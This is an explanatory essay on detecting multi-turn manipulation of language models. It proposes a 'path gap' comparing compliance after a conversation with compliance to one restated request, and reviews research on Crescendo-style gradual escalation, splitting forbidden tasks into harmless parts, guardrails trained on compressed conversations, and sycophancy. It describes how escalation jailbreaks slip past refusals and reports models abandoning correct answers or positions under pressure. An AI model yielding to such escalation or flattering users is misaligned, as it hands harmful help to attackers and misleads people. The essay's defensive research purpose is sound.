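The distinction also affects what a company should do about a dangerous question. If the model tells all three senders how much of a painkiller is dangerous, the poisoner learns the dose whether or not the questions were a trick. But the parent may need that information within minutes. The company has to choose one answer for everyone who might plausibly send those messages, based on who they are likely to be and what the answer would let them do.

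## Can a conversation be tested without guessing what the sender wants?

A company can test whether the earlier turns of a conversation changed the model's answer, even if it cannot tell the student from the poisoner. The test requires the transcript and access to the model, but no information about the sender. It measures only the conversation's effect on the model, so three people who send identical messages will get the same result whatever their intentions.

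### The path gap

Let H be a conversation up to and including its final request. Let S be a single message, sent in a new conversation, that states the same request once with all the facts relevant to it. The path gap is the difference between the model's chances of complying:

G = P(comply | H) − P(comply | S)

If the path gap G is zero, the model is equally likely to comply either way. A positive G means the conversation made the model more likely to comply, and a negative G means less likely. The rise from 47% to 83% in the Wharton commitment test resembles a path gap of 36 percentage points, although the control in that test was the bare request.

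A tester has to estimate both chances by running the model repeatedly. Suppose it complies in 40 of 50 runs after the conversation and in 20 of 50 runs after the single message. G is then 0.8 − 0.4, or 40 points, with a margin of error of about 17 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take more than 600 runs of each kind. That is too slow before every reply, but a company could do it for the few conversations that another detector has flagged.

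The path gap is a candidate test that builds on comparisons researchers have published for other purposes. Nobody yet knows how accurately it would distinguish manipulation from harmless conversation.

### Three variants

The single message S removes everything about the path at once. Two other variants remove only part of it.

| Variant | What the tester changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | Puts the request and its facts in one message | The facts |
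| Reordering | Shuffles the turns | The user's messages |
| Removing replies | Replaces the model's earlier replies with neutral text | The user's messages and their order |

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tried restating on harmless tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems. They cut 600 instructions into pieces and gave them to 15 models in three forms: the original instruction, one message listing the pieces, and a conversation in which a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Models scored 95.1% as well with the list as with the original, so cutting up the instruction did little damage. Spreading the pieces over turns lowered the average score by 39%. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on those answers.

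A closing message that repeated all the pieces recovered only part of the lost performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% without this recap and 76.6% with it, compared with 93.0% for the original instruction. The earlier turns evidently still affected the model while they remained in the transcript, so S has to go into a new conversation.

Newer models have the same weakness. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that spreading a task over turns lowered accuracy by 36.3 percentage points on average across eight models. Adding discussion that didn't change the task lowered accuracy by another 4.4 points. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 did better at coding, keeping at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn condition.

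These studies measured whether models got tasks right, not whether they were willing to try. They still show that harmless conversations can have large path effects, so a tester can't treat every gap as suspicious. The tester needs to compare each gap with those in harmless conversations of similar length and subject.

Reordering mattered less in one recent study. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) examined how a simulated user's personal disclosures affect a model's later replies. They graded disclosures from public facts to emotional vulnerability, planned conversations with different sequences of grades, and scored four models on 26 behaviours, such as accepting the user's framing of a problem. In two sets of conversations, they changed the order of the grades but kept the average, the peak and the peak's position the same. Reordering made a significant difference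 in only 5 of 416 comparisons in one set and 1 of 416 in the other. Changing both how deep the disclosures went and how long they lasted made a difference in 85 of 416.

That fits the view that Crescendo works through accumulated text. But Kwok and colleagues generated new messages for each sequence instead of shuffling the same ones, and confiding in a model is not much like asking it for something dangerous. In the *SoK* experiments, a random order did make escalation much less effective on Llama 3.

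Shuffling can also turn a conversation into nonsense. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that a random order may, for instance, put a change to a variable before its definition. If compliance falls after a shuffle, the model may have failed to follow the conversation. A tester could allow only orders in which each message comes after whatever it refers to. But if five messages each refer to the one before, only the original order out of 120 qualifies, so this variant would not work on a typical Crescendo conversation.

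For the third variant, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed 2,973 finished conversations on harmless tasks. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the final answer again. On tasks with a right answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. In a smaller test, filler as long as the original replies had almost the same average effect as the single word, so the shorter transcript does not explain the change.

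The same study shows why one rerun is not enough. The researchers chose 60 cases in which replacing a single reply had a large effect and repeated each replacement twice, with the model's randomness setting at zero. Only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times. This variation also affects a result from Huang and colleagues, who took 96 cases where an old answer had contaminated a new one and replaced the earlier replies with filler. The contamination disappeared in all 96, but they had picked these cases because it had occurred once, so some would probably have come out clean on a second try with the original replies.

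Removing replies creates another problem with attacks. If the last message asks for more about the third item in a list that was removed, the model cannot comply. The tester then has to rewrite the message so that it makes sense alone, which is close to restating it.

### Training guardrails on restated conversations

Restating can also reduce the computation guardrails need. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) trained guardrails on compressed conversations instead of full ones. The compression, called M2S for "multi-turn to single-turn", discards the model's replies and puts the user's messages in one list, which is hyphenated, numbered, or written to look like Python code. The guardrail reads the list and labels it safe or unsafe.

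Kim trained three existing guardrails, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 779 conversations, roughly half of them unsafe. Kim then tested them on SafeDialBench, a collection of 2,037 multi-turn attacks. The table gives each guardrail's recall in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Guardrail | Full conversations | Hyphens | Numbers | Python form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |
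| Nemotron | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| LlamaGuard | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |

Compression worked best when Qwen3Guard was given the conversation as a hyphenated list. Recall rose by 38.9 percentage points, and the text shrank from 3,231 tokens per conversation to 173. The other two guardrails performed worse with every list format.

The reduction was larger in training. Suppose a conversation has n turns, with u tokens in each message and r in each reply. Kim's full-conversation method trains on the first turn, then the first two, and so on up to all n, which takes n(n + 1)(u + r)/2 tokens, and it also has to generate the replies. The compressed method uses about nu tokens. With ten turns and 100 tokens in each message and reply, the full method takes 11,000 tokens for training and 10,000 for generating replies, while the compressed method takes 1,000. On Kim's data, the full method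 took 15.7 million tokens in total and the compressed method took 169,000, a 93-fold difference.

However, much of this saving does not come from compression. If the replies already existed and the full method trained only on finished conversations, it would need 2,000 tokens in the example, only twice as many as the compressed method.

The accuracy figures also need caution. Changing hyphens to numbers left the user's words intact but lowered Qwen3Guard's recall from 93.8% to 33.6%, so the guardrail had learned something about the format as well as about attacks. Its score on full conversations was exactly 54.9% in all three training runs, which is odd for separately trained models and makes that baseline doubtful. Most importantly, Kim gives no false-positive rate for the main test, and a guardrail that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%. In a side test with hyphens, LlamaGuard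 flagged one of 93 benign conversations (1.1%), but that sample is small and doesn't show how often the successful Qwen3Guard version would flag harmless users.

Defensive M2S does not measure a path gap, because it never compares two answers from the chat model, but its compression method is relevant to how S is written. In the earlier work that Kim builds on, the same compression often made attacks on chat models more successful, by up to 17.5 percentage points. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that Crescendo still worked as one long message. If S just copies the user's messages into a list, it may keep whatever made the attack work, and a successful attack could have a gap of zero or less. S therefore has to be a plain request, without the text that led up to it.

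### Good reasons, mistaken refusals and split tasks

Earlier turns can change an answer for good reason. A reader may doubt a theorem, then rightly accept it after working through three lemmas, which are smaller results proved first and used in the larger proof. The path gap allows for this by including the relevant facts in S, here the lemmas and their proofs. An honest proof should then have a small gap. It may not be zero, because a model might check each lemma more carefully when it deals with one at a time.

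The information included in S can matter more than the conversation itself. In Zheng and colleagues' study of users with harmless purposes, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 29.7 percentage points more of the needed information in a clarifying conversation than in response to the bare request, but only 4 points more than in response to a single request that stated the purpose. The study measured information rather than compliance, but it shows how the effect of leaving a fact out of S can be mistaken for an effect of the path.

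A model sometimes wrongly refuses even a complete request. If a conversation then gets a useful answer, it has corrected a mistake, but the path gap will still be large. The gap shows that the two answers differ, not which is right, so someone still has to judge whether the model should have complied. A company that always trusted the direct answer would make its model's mistaken refusals permanent.

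Measuring the gap for one request can miss a forbidden task split into harmless parts. If a user divides the task into five requests, each of which the model would grant to anyone, the gap for the fifth is zero because the model would have answered it without the other four. A tester could instead compare the conversation's combined output with the model's response to a single request for the whole task. If the model completes all five parts in 90% of conversations but grants the whole request in 5% of cases, the gap is 85 points.

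But to write that single request, the tester has to decide what the parts would be used for together. The pieces of a chemistry course could be put to many uses, most of them innocent, so choosing one means guessing the sender's purpose, which the test was supposed to avoid. Gradual escalation requires less guessing, since the user usually states what they want in the last message.

### Reasons, precedent and pressure

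One reply to these objections is that the source of a gap matters more than its size. Information and reasons ought to change a model's answer, but precedent and pressure ought not to. On this view, a tester should measure how much each of these contributes to the gap.

Let B be the bare request, without any supporting facts. The whole effect of the earlier turns then has two parts:

P(comply | H) − P(comply | B) = [P(comply | S) − P(comply | B)] + G

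The bracketed term is the effect of the information and reasons. The path gap, G, is what remains. If a model complies 30% of the time with the bare request, 50% when the reasons are included, and 80% after the full conversation, then the reasons account for 20 percentage points and the path for 30.

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far evidence should move a belief. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose a model gives a claim a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true. The odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. If the user then only repeats the evidence, the chance should stay at 50%, and any further rise is a response to repetition.

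*BASIL* (2025) applies this ideal to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, and finds that models shift towards the user's view more than the evidence justifies. But in ordinary conversation nobody knows the exact probabilities, so *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule only as a standard. It says that reducing sycophancy on factual questions without reducing useful learning from the conversation remains an open goal.

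*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) has a simpler design that needs no probabilities. After a model answers a question, the user does one of three things:

- suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure;
- supplies evidence as a reference note;
- makes the same points as a personal opinion.

The first test applies pressure without reasons. A model should resist that pressure but accept good evidence, whoever supplies it. Training a model never to change its answer would improve its score on the first test and ruin its scores on the other two. A defence against multi-turn manipulation could fail in the same way.

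Telling a model that it gave a certain answer earlier can also move it to that answer, even without any reasons. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. They then named a position the model had not preferred and attributed it to the model itself, to the user or to another AI, with no argument. GPT-4o switched to the position 91% of the time when it was supposedly its own earlier answer, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. The five newer models switched to their supposed earlier answers only 12% to 42% of the time, but this was still 5 to 27 percentage points more often than they switched to positions attributed to another AI.

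An appeal to precedent can also be a reason. Suppose the pharmacy student says that the model should give the dangerous dose of one painkiller because it has already given the dose of another. The student is relying on the principle that like cases should be treated alike. That principle supports giving the second dose only if the model was right to give the first. If the first answer was a mistake, the model would be just as consistent if it withdrew that answer and refused the second request.

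Pressure can also be informative. If a child has swallowed tablets, a parent who writes that there is no time to lose is pressing the model and telling it something important. To put that fact into S, the tester has to assume that it is true. A tester who separates reasons from pressure therefore doesn't have to guess what the sender wants, but still has to decide whether to believe what the sender says.

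### How far models' positions move

Arguments about a model's own values are a harder case because the parties may disagree about what counts as a good reason. Several studies have measured how much such arguments sway models.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their positions on 30 moral dilemmas and on whether to grant 30 risky requests. Two models then debated each question for ten rounds, or one tried to persuade the other, and the researchers asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which each choice of action implied a position. The table shows how often the models changed.

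| Model | Stated position, after debate | Stated position, after persuasion with facts | Action, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% |

These two models now have successors. The researchers chose risky requests on which the models disagreed, so many were probably borderline. Claude often refused these requests and was likely to convince its partner that they were harmful, so some of the changes were towards caution. The figures therefore do not mean that debate made the models less safe.

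In a separate test, models read long political texts with nobody trying to persuade them. When Geng and colleagues hid the 10 to 200 sentences most relevant to each question, Grok 4 still changed its position in 83% to 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than specific information. But Grok 4 also changed its position in 77% to 90% of cases when it read only the relevant sentences. Because those sentences alone produced nearly as much change as the rest of the text, the test does not separate the effect of reasons from the effect of context very well.

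*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) distinguished good changes of mind from bad ones by using questions with known answers. It exposed nine models to three turns of persuasion, either towards the correct answer or away from it. On knowledge questions, even the best model, GPT-4o, kept its correct answer in only 27.3% of cases after three misleading turns. On safety questions it resisted far better, but it was also slow to accept valid corrections. It did not reliably follow the better argument on either kind of question.

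The first turn of persuasion had the largest effect, and stated positions also changed early in Geng and colleagues' study. A single message might therefore produce much of the same change, which would make the path gap small. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) tested this by giving models political arguments either in one message or over several turns and scoring their stance from −2 to 2. The effect of spreading out an argument depended on the model. After an opposing argument, DeepSeek's average score was −0.53 in both cases, while Llama 3.2's was 0.07 with one message and −0.62 over several turns.

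*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) deals with values directly. Its benchmark asks a model to affirm a commitment, presents a philosophical argument against it, and continues the challenge over further turns. The main score counts any sign of giving way as capitulation. That suits commitments a model should never drop, but the score cannot distinguish a model that yielded to pressure from one that noticed a real flaw in its position.

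Restating the user's reasons without the rest of the conversation could help here. Suppose a user argues over ten turns that a model's rule against discussing dangerous doses is wrong. The user says that textbooks print the figures, that people at risk of an accidental overdose need them, that the model has already conceded half the point, and that another refusal would prove its values are fake. Only the first two claims belong in the restatement, S. If the model changes its view after reading S, the reasons were enough to persuade it. If it changes its view only after the full conversation, the cause was probably the claimed concession, the taunt, or simply the amount of text.

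### Socratic questions and the heap

A long argument in small steps can be honest. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an uneducated boy how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy proposes doubling the side. If the side is 2, the area is 4, and doubling the side gives an area of 16 instead of 8. More questions lead him to the square drawn on the diagonal of the original, which has an area of 8. Nearly every question is leading, and Socrates knows from the start where they are going.

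The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, has the same shape. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap. If removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then after 9,999 removals the single remaining grain is still a heap, which is false. Each step seems plausible, and philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with the argument.

Gradual escalation can work as an unspoken sorites argument. If each request adds too little to the model's last answer to prompt a refusal, the model will eventually supply what it would have refused at the start.

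The boy in the *Meno* takes back his first answer when it leads to a contradiction. Socratic questioning depends on such retractions because it aims to find out which of a person's beliefs must be given up. A sorites argument, by contrast, works only if the earlier agreements stay fixed. When it reaches an absurd conclusion, it is sensible to reject a step, even without knowing which one. A model that can retract an earlier answer is much harder to mislead than one that treats every earlier answer as settled.

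Models' moral judgements may also be easier to shift in small steps. In another experiment, Wang and Koch gave models arguments for positions at different distances from the models' own on the seven-point scale. For positions up to two points away, the models moved 30% to 50% of the distance. For positions at least four points away, they moved only 7% to 24%.

If a model's position is at 1 and a user wants to move it to 7, one argument for 7 that closes 10% of the distance moves the model to 1.6. But if the user always argues for a position two points beyond the model's current one, and each argument closes 40% of that distance, the model moves 0.8 points at a time and reaches 5 after five arguments. This assumes that each new position becomes the starting point for the next argument, which Wang and Koch did not test because they used single short prompts. They also found no such pattern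 on factual questions for most models, though they used only 17 such questions.

### How doubt accumulates

Suppose an argument has 20 steps, each 95% likely to hold, and that they hold or fail independently. The chance that all of them hold is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. It falls below half at the fourteenth step. For a 90% chance that all 20 hold, each step would have to be about 99.5% likely.

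A model that considers one step at a time may accept each one. If it then treats each acceptance as certainly correct, it discards a 5% doubt at every turn and doesn't track the accumulated doubt, which should have grown to 64% by the end.

The turns in a real conversation are rarely independent. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that each reply depends on everything before it, so statistics that treat turns as independent observations can mislead. The same applies to the steps of an argument. If the truth of all 20 steps depends only on one shared assumption that is 95% likely, the chance that they all hold is still 95%.

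The heap is the opposite extreme. Exactly one of the 20 steps crosses a boundary, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. Each step is therefore 95% likely to be safe, but the chance that all 20 are safe is zero. Gradual escalation towards something the model should refuse resembles this case more than the independent one, so the model's confidence in each step is almost no evidence that the whole sequence is safe.

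These figures are the chance that every step holds, not the chance that the conclusion is true, because a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it fails.

### All the premises at once

The obvious remedy is to put every premise in one message and ask the model to judge the whole argument. This does little harm to an honest argument. The proof in the *Meno* is just as good on a single page, and a program that checks formal proofs gives the same result however long the proof took to write. The heap argument looks much worse on a single page, where the reader can see the false conclusion next to the step that the argument repeats thousands of times. Laban and Hayashi's results also suggest that models handle material better when they get it all at once.

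If a model accepts a conclusion after 20 turns but rejects it when given the same premises all at once, its acceptance depended on the conversation and not only on the argument. A company then has good reason to distrust the answer, whatever the user's motives, because even a sincere user may have led the model, and perhaps themselves, into a mistake.

Passing the test shows much less. GPT-4o's poor record under misleading persuasion suggests that a bad argument in one message could also succeed. An argument's premises may also be true but one-sided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accurate information might manipulate people through the choice of what to include, as nutrition labels might lead shoppers to think about health instead of taste. And a manipulator can use a sound argument, as when Gorin's planner gives a friend good advice in order to be trusted later.

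The result can also depend on who lists the premises. People leave many of them unstated, and a tester who fills them in can make an argument look better or worse than it was. A model could list them, but one that has just spent 20 turns agreeing with the user may describe the argument too favorably. A fresh copy of the model, or a different model, would be safer.

A model may still be unable to find the faulty step, but it can decline to act without finding it. If the argument concludes that the model should give out dangerous instructions, a 36% chance that all the premises hold is a poor basis for doing so. The model can say that the argument is interesting without acting on it.
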